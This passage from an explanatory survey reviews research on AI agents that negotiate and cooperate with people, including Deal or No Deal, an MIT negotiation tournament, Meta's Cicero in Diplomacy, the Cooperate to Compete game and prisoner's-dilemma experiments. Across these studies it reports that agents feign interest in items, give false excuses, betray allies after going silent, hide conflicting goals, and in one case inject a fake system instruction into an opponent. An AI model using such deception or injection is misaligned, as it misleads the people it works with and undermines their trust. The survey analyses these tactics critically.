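It also often began messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that these words usually came at the end of the human dialogues, with little haggling afterwards, so the network predicted that a message beginning with them would close the deal.

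The language drift has a similar origin. When Lewis and colleagues let both agents learn from their conversations, the agents' messages diverged from human language. The reward depended only on how the items were divided, so the agents were free to replace English with any code that both could learn to follow. The same freedom allowed Hanabi agents to invent private meanings for hints. Freezing one partner removed most of this freedom, because the learning agent then had to write messages that a model of human dialogue could follow. To limit drift further, the researchers added one round of training on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates.

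The deceit appeared even with these safeguards. In one game, the agent valued two hats at 5 points each and everything else at nothing. The person valued each of four books at 1 point, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2. The agent first offered the person the ball and asked for everything else. When the person refused, it asked for only the hats, and the person accepted. The agent seemed to give up four books, but it would have scored 10 under either offer.

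Lewis and colleagues found many such cases and concluded that their agents had learned to deceive simply by pursuing their goals. The people in the training data were generally honest, so imitation alone would seldom produce such a message, but the planner ranks messages by the points they lead to, and nothing in the score penalises a false impression. The person comes away with a wrong idea of the agent's goals whether or not this counts as deception. One could argue that it doesn't, because the network had no explicit representation of what the person believed and a greedy opening bid would look the same. This behaviour arose by accident in 2017, but ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League*, a contest for bargaining programs planned for 2027, is to reward agents explicitly for how well they deceive their opponents as well as for the deal.

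### Separating strategy from wording

A network that learns strategy and wording together can damage one while improving the other. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, therefore split the agent into three parts. A parser reduces each incoming message to a dialogue act, a short code for the move it makes. "How about 150?" becomes "propose, price 150", for example. A manager looks only at the sequence of acts and chooses the next one. A generator then finds a suitable sentence in a store of human messages and fills in the price. Reinforcement learning changes only the manager, so it can't ruin the English. Developers can also read the chosen acts and overrule them with rules of their own. (Cicero, which negotiated with several players at once in the board game Diplomacy, later used a similar split.)

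He and colleagues tested this in a game where a buyer and a seller haggle over goods from real Craigslist advertisements. An agent scored 1 if it got its target price, 0 if it settled at the midpoint between the two sides' targets, and −1 if there was no deal. After training on this reward, agents that produced words directly used three sentences for 82% of what they wrote. A typical one opened with "i can pick it up" and ended with the agent's target price. People rated these agents 1.7 out of 5 for how human their behaviour seemed, compared with 2.8 for agents that trained on dialogue acts.

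The better-spoken agent was still a bad negotiator. It had learned to name its price and refuse to move, and it reached a deal with people only 22% of the time. It got its full target price in those deals, which scores 1. If each failure counts as −1, as it did in training, its average score was 0.22 × 1 + 0.78 × (−1) = −0.56. An agent that had only imitated the acts in human dialogues averaged about −0.11, because it closed 84% of its negotiations on roughly even terms. Reinforcement learning had therefore lowered the score it was meant to raise. He and colleagues blame the simulated partner, which often gave in after a few rounds of insistence, whereas people got annoyed.

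Their own remedy was a set of hand-written rules. One agent chose its type of move from human patterns but always split the difference when it named a new price. It reached a deal 75% of the time, got better terms than the imitator, and seemed more human than the other agents. Separating strategy from wording made this fix easy, but it couldn't show which strategy would work on people.

### A tournament of negotiating agents

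Current language models no longer need special training to bargain in good English. In February 2025, MIT researchers organised a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and negotiated with every other agent in both roles. They haggled over the price of a chair, which is zero-sum, and over a rental contract and a job offer, where the parties could trade concessions on several issues. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) first described the competition, and PNAS published the paper in 2026. By then the agents had completed over 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

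Vaccaro and colleagues judged each agent on the value it claimed for itself, the total value both sides created, the impression it left on its counterpart and the number of messages it needed. They also had a language model rate each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and understanding of the other side's needs) and dominance (assertive pursuit of one's own needs), and an agent could be high on both.

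Warm agents reached agreement more often in every kind of negotiation, and their counterparts rated the experience more highly. When there were several issues to trade, warm agents also earned more points overall and created more joint value. In negotiations that ended in a deal, however, they earned less than cold agents. Dominant agents got better terms in those deals but created less joint value, and there was no sign that dominance made a deal more likely. The stubborn agents of 2017 and 2018 failed because of the same trade-off between terms and agreement.

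An entry called "The Art of the Deal", told to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, drove away so many counterparts that it struggled to claim any value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned from listening to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well at both. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many entrants had expected ruthlessness to work. Between the practice round and the final, entrants on average made their agents colder and more dominant.

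The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by working through its role, its priorities, the other side's likely interests and its walk-away point, and kept this analysis hidden from its counterparts. Another agent, "Inject+Voss", sent opponents what looked like a system instruction to list their offers from opening to final, with a false assurance that it would not see the answer. This trick made it one of the best agents at claiming value, but its counterparts rated it in the bottom 4%.

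These are mostly correlations between the style of the instructions and the results, all from one small model that OpenAI released in 2024. Few of the negotiations involved people. In a side experiment, 259 people bargained with the agents, and their ratings correlated moderately with those from AI counterparts (0.54). People therefore probably notice warmth too, but the correlation doesn't show that warmth makes them more likely to agree. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, adds that warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it can't walk away. A customer who has to deal with a company's only complaints agent may be in that position.

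### Simulated people react differently

Both early experiments went wrong because the practice partner did not behave like a person. Modern language models imitate people much better. In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how far these models can be trusted to stand in for people. They ran 2,000 conversations in which GPT-4o played both the AI agent and the human, then had 290 real people talk to agents set up the same way.

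In two of the five scenarios, a job candidate negotiates salary and starting date with an AI hiring manager. One version is zero-sum. In the other, the starting date matters less to the candidate than to the manager, so a trade can help both. For example, a salary of $105,000 with a June 1 start earns the manager 4,500 points and the candidate 2,300. If the candidate accepts August 1 in return for $110,000, the manager gets 5,400 and the candidate 3,000. In the zero-sum version, the same change would lower the candidate's score from 3,900 to 3,000.

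In the remaining scenarios, the AI agent had a reason to hide something. For example, a sales agent could earn more by not telling a customer that a product was unsuitable. Cohen and colleagues varied five traits of the agent, including its warmth, its expertise and its transparency, which here meant that the other party could sometimes read its internal reasoning.

In the simulated job negotiations, the candidate's personality had the greatest influence. Extraverted candidates had warmer conversations, and agreeable ones scored fewer points. With real people, the agent's traits mattered most, especially its transparency. In the sales scenario, the results almost completely reversed when people replaced the simulated customers. Transparency lowered another language model's ratings of how truthful the agent was and how much the customer learned and gained when the customer was simulated, but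 raised them when the customer was a person. The people themselves, however, found the transparent agent less truthful.

People who could read the agent's reasoning may have trusted it less because they saw it weighing its own interests against theirs. If so, their lower trust was a sensible reaction to a real conflict rather than a defect of transparency. In the job negotiations, too, people thought a transparent agent was less truthful and felt that they had achieved less, even in the version where transparency was associated with higher negotiation scores. Klein and colleagues ask any team player to be observable, which makes an agent easier to work with when it shares people's goals but also easier to distrust when their goals conflict.

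The comparison has weaknesses. Only 25 of the 290 people scored low on agreeableness, so the human study had little chance of finding a strong effect of that trait. Each scenario had 58 participants, split among five versions of the agent. The statistical method ranks effects by strength but doesn't test whether they are significant. Even so, a developer who relied on the simulations alone would have worried about the user's personality and largely missed what real users cared about.

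### Persuasion without a walkout

The bargaining agent of 2017 annoyed people so much that they left, which gave them some protection. Recent models can be more effective and more pleasant. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The researchers, mainly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, measured how far each persuader moved people's agreement with a policy on a 0-to-100 scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

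Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. The debaters had chosen the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and earned bonuses for doing well. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity, and increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence. Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence, and people rated it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

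Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when a persuader was making things up (the correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and the sense that the partner had lied was 0.05).

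Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. All the conversations were in writing, between strangers, with paid volunteers, so a trusted friend or a salesperson talking face to face might be more persuasive than the debaters. But an assistant that someone consults every day has many more chances to persuade them than it would in a single 14-minute chat.

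### Which skills a collaborator can use

Working out what the other side values is as useful to a collaborator as to a rival, since it is the only way to find trades like the hat for the book. Thinking a few turns ahead and preparing as thoroughly as NegoMate did are equally useful to both. A collaborator also needs some firmness. The imitation agent of 2017 gave way too easily, and an assistant with the same habit would drop a sound objection as soon as its user pushed back. But unlike a rival, a collaborator should hold out because it has a reason, and should say what the reason is.

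Competitive habits become dangerous when they corrupt the signals that joint work relies on. "I agree" is a grounding act, and it is worthless from an agent that uses it to soften up its partner. Feigned interest gives people a false model of the agent, so they plan around goals it doesn't have. Tricking people into revealing private information, or overwhelming them with claims regardless of accuracy, would do more harm in a collaboration than in open bargaining, because people are less guarded with a partner who is supposed to be on their side. An agent can use warmth to cooperate or to compete, and someone talking to Therapist 2.0 would have had no easy way to tell why it was listening.

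A shared score removes much of the motive to deceive. In the game with the two valuable hats, the agent's opening offer was worth 12 points in total, 10 for itself and 2 for the person, while the final deal was worth 16. An agent rewarded for the total would have had no reason to ask for the books. But a better reward does not guarantee better behaviour with people. He et al. also trained an agent to make its Craigslist deals fair, but its deals with real people were less even than those of the agent that only imitated human moves. It had practised on the same kind of simulated partner as the stubborn agents. Later systems that learn to collaborate, such as CollabLLM and AssistanceZero, also train on simulated users.

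## Cicero: making and keeping agreements in Diplomacy

Deal or No Deal carried out any division that both players recorded, so neither could go back on the deal. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing obliges them to keep their promises. In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, the first AI agent to play the full game at the level of strong human players. Its designers wanted it to win while mostly telling other players the truth about its plans, but whether it did so is still in dispute.

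### One winner and no binding promises

Each player controls the armies and fleets of one European power just before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) explains that a unit's attack on another of equal strength fails. If a neighbouring unit supports the attack, it succeeds by two against one. Players often can't make progress alone, so they have to ask each other for support.

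Allies must coordinate, because a support order specifies the exact move it supports and has no effect if the other player orders something else. They also compete for shares of a fixed total score. Cicero's games stopped after eight game years if nobody had won, and each player's share was then proportional to the square of their number of supply centres. Three survivors with 16, 10 and 8 centres would get 61%, 24% and 15%. While an alliance lasts, its members can also collaborate by proposing joint attacks, objecting to each other's ideas and revising the plan from turn to turn.

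### Predicting and planning

As in Overcooked, self-play alone does not produce a good partner for people. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe an earlier agent that played Diplomacy without dialogue. It was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did poorly with several human players. Cicero's designers therefore started from 125,261 games people had played online. About 40,000 of these included conversations, totaling 12.9 million messages.

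They used these records to train an imitation model, which predicts a player's moves from the board and the conversation. Imitation alone is unreliable, since the model can pick up accidental correlations between words and moves. Cicero's planner therefore assumes that each player wants to score well but also tends to behave as the imitation model predicts. It gives each player the following quantity to maximise:

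*U* = expected score − λ × *D*

*D* measures how far the player's move probabilities depart from the imitation model's, and λ sets how much that departure matters. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the probability of a move is proportional to *τ* × *e*<sup>*Q*/λ</sup>, where *τ* is the imitation model's probability for the move and *Q* is the move's expected score. The planner repeats this calculation, updating its predictions for all the players together.

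Suppose England has promised to withdraw a fleet, and the imitation model puts the chance of withdrawal at 80% and of an attack at 20%. An outright win scores 1, and England can expect 0.20 from withdrawing and 0.25 from attacking. With λ at 1, the predicted chance of an attack is 21%. It rises to 40% with λ at 0.05 and to 97% with λ at 0.01. (Cicero used a range of values for λ.) Cicero therefore allows for dishonest partners without a separate lie detector, because it treats a promise as evidence but gives it less weight when England has more to gain by breaking it.

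Cicero chooses its own move similarly, picking the one with the highest value of *Q* + λ × ln *τ*, which favors moves that a person would probably make after the same conversation. But λ is only 0.003 here. If the conversation makes keeping a promise four times as likely as breaking it, keeping it gets an advantage of 0.003 × ln 4, or about 0.004. On the scale used above, Cicero would break the promise to gain half a percent of the total score. Bakhtin and colleagues kept λ small so that conversations would shape Cicero's expectations of others more than its own choices.

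### From plan to message

Before Cicero writes to another player, it chooses an intent, a set of planned moves for itself and that player. For itself, it uses the move it currently plans to make. For the other player, it considers moves they are fairly likely to make, either because the moves would benefit them or because the conversation suggests them, and selects the one that is best for Cicero.

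A language model turns the intent into a message. To train it, the designers had to label millions of human messages with the moves each one implied. The moves players actually made were a poor guide, because people lie and change their minds. The designers therefore trained a labelling model on the records after removing the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest, judged by how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be on the following turn. Experts rated 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages as consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version that saw the board but not the intent.

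Several filters then check each draft. A set of 16 classifiers checks for nonsense. Another filter blocks messages that make Cicero's planned move seem less likely, and in a test it caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan. A value filter estimates how each draft would change the recipient's behaviour, and it rejects the worst drafts when a lot depends on the choice. Without this filter, Cicero could tell a neighbour which territory it was about to attack.

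Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the whole process with an exchange in which Cicero plays Austria:

1. Cicero has asked Italy to support its move into Bohemia. Italy asks for support into Bulgaria in return.
2. The planner predicts everyone's moves again in light of this request. In the resulting intent, Austria's army moves from Vienna to Bohemia and Italy's army in Tyrolia supports it.
3. The language model drafts replies that fit the intent, and the filters check them. Cicero sends "Sure thing! I have ordered SER to support GRE to BUL", which means that its unit in Serbia will support Italy's move from Greece to Bulgaria.
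4. Cicero recalculates its plan after every message it sends or receives. When time runs out, it submits the latest version. If nothing has changed, Austria moves into Bohemia and Italy gets the promised support.

The other player's answer can change Cicero's plan. In another example, Cicero, as France, offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts with 85% confidence that England will withdraw, and pulls back its own fleet and armies. If England refuses, Cicero attacks. If England agrees but also asks Cicero to abandon two exposed positions, Cicero pulls back the fleet and keeps its armies where they are.

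### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

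The players did not know that one of their opponents was an AI. The website said in general terms that it took part in AI research, and the researchers told everyone after the experiment. Brown and colleagues explain that in earlier games without dialogue, some players had tried to identify the agent to attack it. The results therefore show how well Cicero negotiates with people who think it is a person.

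### What Cicero's honesty covered

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that Cicero reached this level while being "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to, although it occasionally contradicted its own plans. But Peter Park and colleagues have accused it of deception. They disagree partly about which statements have to be honest. Cicero's design ties its messages to the moves it plans for the current turn, but for later turns, the intended moves come from a model that imitates people. A promise to help next year therefore reflects what a human player might do, not a plan that Cicero has made.

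Another gap is that Cicero could hide its plans by staying silent. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, describes this habit in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour. When Cicero planned to attack an ally, every honest draft would have put the attack at risk, so the value filter rejected them all and Cicero sent the ally no message. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, a 2023 paper on deception, also cites Cicero as an agent that hides information strategically.

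On the next turn, Cicero often wrote something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time" and added that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra thinks it learned this from human players, who often say it after a silence. The excuse was false, but it worked surprisingly well unless Cicero repeated it to the same person. None of the checks on intent would have caught the excuse, because it was about the past and the intent contains only planned moves.

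An agent can also mislead without words. Diplodocus, which Meta built for Diplomacy without dialogue, once moved into Zijlstra's territory and then seemed to make amends by supporting his units when they did not need it. He took this as an offer of alliance and left himself open, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. Diplodocus may not have planned this as a trick, but a rule requiring honest messages could not have prevented it.

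### Persuasion or tactics?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, asked whether Cicero won by negotiating well or by choosing good moves. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. This time the people knew they faced an AI. Before each negotiation, they entered their planned moves. They also marked each lie they sent and each message they received that they believed was a lie.

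Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but they held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. With each of the seven powers, Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than people playing the same power.

The researchers used a program to compare what players said with what they did. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the recipient made a move they had not planned before the negotiation.

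| | Cicero to people | People to Cicero | People to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Messages the sender marked as a lie | – | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | – | 7.1% |
| Attempts at persuasion that worked | 10.9% | 8.6% | 21.1% |

(The rates of deliberate lying here count messages to each kind of recipient separately. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both numbers by all the messages people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%.)

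People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, even though the program found that Cicero broke fewer commitments. Their suspicions are weak evidence, since people spotted only five of the 45 lies they told one another. The program also made errors. Only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it could not detect a broken promise of alliance unless the promise named a specific move. It would also have missed the silences and false excuses that Zijlstra describes. Cicero may have kept its commitments about individual moves more often than people did, but these figures can't establish that it was more honest overall.

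The evidence that Cicero was less persuasive than people is stronger, because when the program flagged persuasion, it was right 81% of the time. Cicero's attempts to persuade worked about half as often as people's attempts to persuade each other.

In another 180 games between copies of Cicero, three of the seven could send messages. Some could write freely, some could send only messages about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The best condition gained only 0.2 supply centres over random messages, which could easily be chance, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. This suggests that Cicero's strength was mainly tactical. But copies of the same agent already predict each other well, and a human ally who gets random messages would soon look for another partner, so the experiment doesn't show that Cicero could have beaten people in the league without talking sensibly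 to them.

### A true statement of intent is not a commitment

Suppose Cicero, playing France, tells England that it will leave the English Channel, and plans to do so. England sends its fleet north to face Russia. Before the deadline, Germany makes Cicero a better offer, the planner recalculates, and Cicero stays in the Channel. Cicero's message was true when sent, but England is now exposed because it believed the message.

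England needed to know whether the plan would last until everyone submitted their orders. If England would gain one supply centre by relying on a promise that Cicero keeps and lose two by relying on one that Cicero breaks, relying on the promise is worthwhile only if the chance that Cicero keeps it is above two thirds. A commitment goes beyond a sincere statement of the current plan because the promise becomes a reason not to change that plan later. If the plan has to change anyway, whoever made the promise must give notice in time, as Klein and colleagues' Basic Compact requires.

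Cicero had little of either. Its past messages only slightly affected its choice of moves, and its value filter tended to block a timely warning because England could have used it to defend itself. A larger λ would make Cicero stick more closely to what it had said, but would lower its score somewhat. Because the bonus depends on what a human player would do after the same conversation, Cicero would at best become about as reliable as the people it imitates.

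This is fair play in Diplomacy, where all players know that agreements are not binding, and a player who always gave notice before attacking would rarely win. An assistant's user has not accepted any such rule. If the assistant says it will finish a report by noon and then switches to another task without telling the user, it doesn't help the user that the assistant meant what it said at the time.

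Designers can also make agreements enforceable. In the 2022 study *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Diplomacy agents agree on joint plans through binding contracts. A partner can rely on such a contract completely, but neither side can react alone to bad news. Margaret Gilbert's rule for joint activities is similar, since it requires everyone's consent to a change. For most everyday work, a duty to give notice would probably be enough, and it would leave both sides free to change the plan.

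### People and language models in Cooperate to Compete

Language models can now play games of alliance and betrayal without the special training that Cicero needed. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software for testing any language model on the full game of Diplomacy. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a simpler game, loosely based on Risk, that depends more on negotiation and less on tactics. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions. They see only the territories they hold or border. Once per turn, a player can open a private negotiation of up to eight messages, and no agreement is binding. Players can also send troops to support an opponent, which gives them something concrete to promise.

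Forty students and academics played 82 games, each against three AI players. O'Neill and colleagues then replayed the same starting positions with only AI players. They filled the seat they were studying with either a mix of six models or Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest.

| | People | Mixed AI players | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
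| Promises of support given per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations with deception | not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

People bargained harder than the AI players. They walked away from more negotiations, made simpler deals and hardly ever promised troops. They were also less reliable, but the difference is statistically significant only in comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between people and the mixed AI players could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.43), although the paper's summary says without qualification that people are significantly less reliable. The percentages are also not strictly comparable, because the promises differed in kind. A player can keep a promise of troops with a single action, but may have to resist temptation for many turns to keep a promise not to attack.

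Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the most agreements but also deceived its partners more often than the mixed AI players did. (A language model judged deception from each AI player's recorded private reasoning, so there is no figure for people.) A player can do both by carrying out every promised move while hiding that it wants the same region as its ally. In one game, an AI player concealed such a conflict early, formed an alliance, and attacked its ally on the winning turn. A record of kept promises is therefore not enough to show that a partner is honest about its goals.

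Deception helped AI players win, at least against other language models. When O'Neill and colleagues told the players to deceive when necessary, deception rose from 21.1% to 83.0% of negotiations, and their win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. The share of agreements they kept fell only from 70.6% to 62.2%. Their opponents rarely turned down a deal, so the same tactics might fail against people who bargain harder. Players that could not negotiate won only 12.3% of their games, so negotiation mattered more here than it did between copies of Cicero.

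Another instruction, to choose one ally and return to it every turn, made the AI players more trustworthy. They kept 77.0% of their agreements and deceived in only 7.4% of negotiations. They won less often, 16.7% of the time, though that drop could be chance. Dealing repeatedly with the same partner seems to encourage reliability even when nothing enforces a promise, although every alliance has to end in a game with a single winner.

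## A chatbot as partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Promises in Diplomacy are fragile partly because the players compete for a fixed total score. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players can do well, and each can respond to the other's previous move. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) used this game to test whether talking to a chatbot helps people cooperate with it.

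They recruited 234 people at two British university laboratories. Each person played seven games, either with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, or with other participants. In every round, both players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and scored as follows (the person's points come first):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Person cooperates | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
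| Person defects | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Each point was worth 8 pence in one randomly chosen game. GPT-5.2 began every game with no memory of earlier ones, and the people who played with it knew it was a chatbot.

### Why cooperation can last

In a single round, a player does better by defecting whatever the partner does, as in the earlier example of sharing sales data. Repetition can change this if the partner reacts to the player's earlier moves. For example, a partner following a rule called grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game.

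If each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, a person who earns *x* points in every round can expect a total of *x* + 0.8*x* + 0.64*x* + … = 5*x*. A person who always cooperates can therefore expect 5 × 30 = 150 points. A person who defects at the start gets 37 points once and 17 in each later round, for an expected total of 37 + 0.8 × (5 × 17) = 105.

The same comparison gives the lowest continuation chance at which cooperation holds. If the chance of another round is *δ*, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

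30 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 37 + 17*δ* / (1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 30 ≥ 37 − 20*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 7/20, or 0.35. The experiment's *δ* of 0.8 is well above that.

This shows only that cooperation is possible. If each player expects the other to always defect, each does best by defecting too, and both earn 85 points. A person's best choice therefore depends on what they expect their partner to do. Suppose they think the partner follows grim trigger with probability *p* and otherwise always defects. If the person also follows grim trigger, they earn 150 points against a grim-trigger partner and 68 against one who always defects. If they always defect, they earn 105 and 85. Cooperating is better on average when *p* is above 17/62, or about 27%. Conversation doesn't change the payoffs, but it may raise a person's estimate of *p* above that level.

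### What one conversation changed

Anwar and Georgalos compared four treatments. The percentages show how often participants cooperated, leaving out the choices of the AI.

| Partner and chat | Participants | All rounds | First rounds | Last three games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 49% | 58% | 55% |
| AI, one chat before each game | 72 | 84% | 91% | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 85% | 89% | 83% |
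| Person, chat before every round | 54 | 76% | 83% | 80% |

A single conversation before the game raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added less than one point. People cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with another person, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). In the last three games, the difference shrank to 3 points and could easily have been due to chance.

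The AI cooperated in the first round of at least 89% of games in every treatment, and almost always when there was no chat. When cooperation broke down, the person had defected first in 99.6% of cases without chat, 81.5% with one chat and 95% with chat before every round. The differences between treatments therefore came mainly from how the people behaved.

The treatments also differed in location. Anwar and Georgalos ran the two chat treatments with the AI at Lancaster, then moved to Birmingham for the other two because they had exhausted Lancaster's pool of volunteers. Only the comparison between one chat and many took place within a single laboratory. The change of campus seems unlikely to have produced a gap of 35 points, but it might account for some of the 8-point gap between the AI and a human partner.

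### How people played against each partner

Two people can cooperate equally often while following different rules. One may always cooperate, while the other follows tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move. Anwar and Georgalos estimated which mix of six such rules best explained people's choices, allowing for occasional slips.

| Estimated share of people | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
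|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Repeat a move that paid well, otherwise switch | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Punish a defection for two rounds | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |

Without chat, the largest groups were people who always defected and people who followed grim trigger. Chat almost eliminated the group that always defected. When people could talk before every round, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat with a human partner and unconditional cooperation with the AI. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people reciprocate with a human but cooperate with an AI whatever it does.

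The estimates do not fully support that conclusion. As long as nobody defects, someone who always cooperates makes the same choices as someone who would punish the first defection. Their choices can differ only in rounds that follow a defection, and with chat before every round, these made up just 16% of rounds with the AI and 29% with a human. The difference in unconditional cooperation was not quite significant (*p* = 0.062). The fall in tit-for-tat was significant (*p* = 0.001), but some of it may reflect people being classified under the two similar rules at the bottom of the table instead. Even if the estimates are accurate, more than half of the people who chatted with the AI before every round followed a conditional rule.

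### Whose promises and whose threats?

The chats themselves were very different. The AI usually wrote long messages that set out a plan, and 98% of those it sent before a game contained a recognisable rule, most often tit-for-tat. People stated a rule in 21% of their messages to the AI before a game and in only 3% when they could chat every round. Messages between two people had a median length of two words. (People had 40 seconds to chat with each other but two or three minutes with the AI, to allow for its slower replies.)

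Anwar and Georgalos report that participants nearly always kept their promises to cooperate but often did not carry out their threats. When participants had promised to cooperate if their partner did, and that condition held, they cooperated in 94% of cases with one chat and 98% with chat before every round. Participants who had threatened to punish defection defected in 50% of the 108 cases in which their partner had just defected.

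But these figures combine the AI's messages with the participants', and the AI made nearly all the promises and threats. With chat before every round, 64% of its messages contained a threat, compared with under 2% of people's, so it made about 97% of the threats. The finding is therefore mainly about GPT-5.2. There is little evidence about people, who stated only 26 rules in that treatment and acted on 22 of them.

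The chatbot apparently failed to carry out many of its threats, but some of these cases may be forgiveness. If a person defects, apologises and proposes a new start, the chatbot might agree to cooperate and add a warning about next time. The coding would count that as an unfulfilled threat even though the chatbot did what it said it would. Anwar and Georgalos explain a similarly low figure for messages about forgiveness in much the same way.

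### Was it predictability?

Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one conversation was enough because the AI was predictable. It opened by cooperating, did what it said and rarely defected first, which would have left little for later conversations to repair. The Hanabi experiments make this plausible, because people in them also wanted a partner whose moves they could anticipate.

Predictable behaviour cannot have been enough, though. Without chat, GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in 98 to 100% of games, and people still defected about half the time. They had no way to know in advance what it would do. They may have learned some of this from experience, since mutual cooperation rose from 34% of rounds in the first three games to 52% in the last three. If predictability is the explanation, the conversation must have told people at the start what they would otherwise have had to learn by playing.

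Before a game, 78% of the AI's messages discussed the payoffs, about half proposed cooperating, and nearly all contained a commitment. People may also have cooperated because the AI explained why cooperating would be profitable, because it was the first to suggest a plan, or because they felt bound by what they had agreed to. Anwar and Georgalos cite earlier research on human groups in which discussion worked largely by getting people to make commitments that they then kept. They also cite a 2025 study by Niszczota and colleagues in which communication increased cooperation with language models in games with only one round. Being sure that the partner will cooperate doesn't make defecting less profitable in such a game, so communication presumably did more than help people predict their partner's choice.

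The comparison with human pairs is also inconclusive. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), whose payoffs and continuation chance Anwar and Georgalos adopted, found that cooperation between people was about 11 points higher when they chatted before every round than when they chatted only once. But each player in their game saw a signal of the other's move that was wrong 10% of the time, which gave partners false defections to discuss between rounds. With accurate signals, one conversation might have been enough for people too.

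An experiment is still needed that keeps the AI's messages the same and varies how closely it sticks to them. If one chat is enough because the AI is predictable, further chats should help more as the AI becomes less reliable. Nobody asked the participants what they expected the AI to do, and Anwar and Georgalos name doing so as a natural next step.

### An earlier machine that could signal

Before large language models, communication had already turned an algorithm that cooperated poorly with people into a good partner. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms for repeated games and picked the best all-round performer, S++. It learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but when it played with people in four games, fewer than 30% of rounds ended in mutual cooperation. Pairs of people did not consistently cooperate in these games either.

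The researchers then gave S++ the ability to exchange simple messages and called the result S#. It works in a cycle:

1. From the rules of the game, S# computes a set of strategies, called experts. Each comes with messages that describe its plan.
2. It sets aside the experts that cannot reach its current aspiration, which is the average payoff it treats as achievable.
3. Among the rest, it looks for experts that fit its partner's latest proposal. If there are none, it ignores the proposal.
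4. It chooses one expert, follows it for several rounds, and sends that expert's messages from a fixed list.
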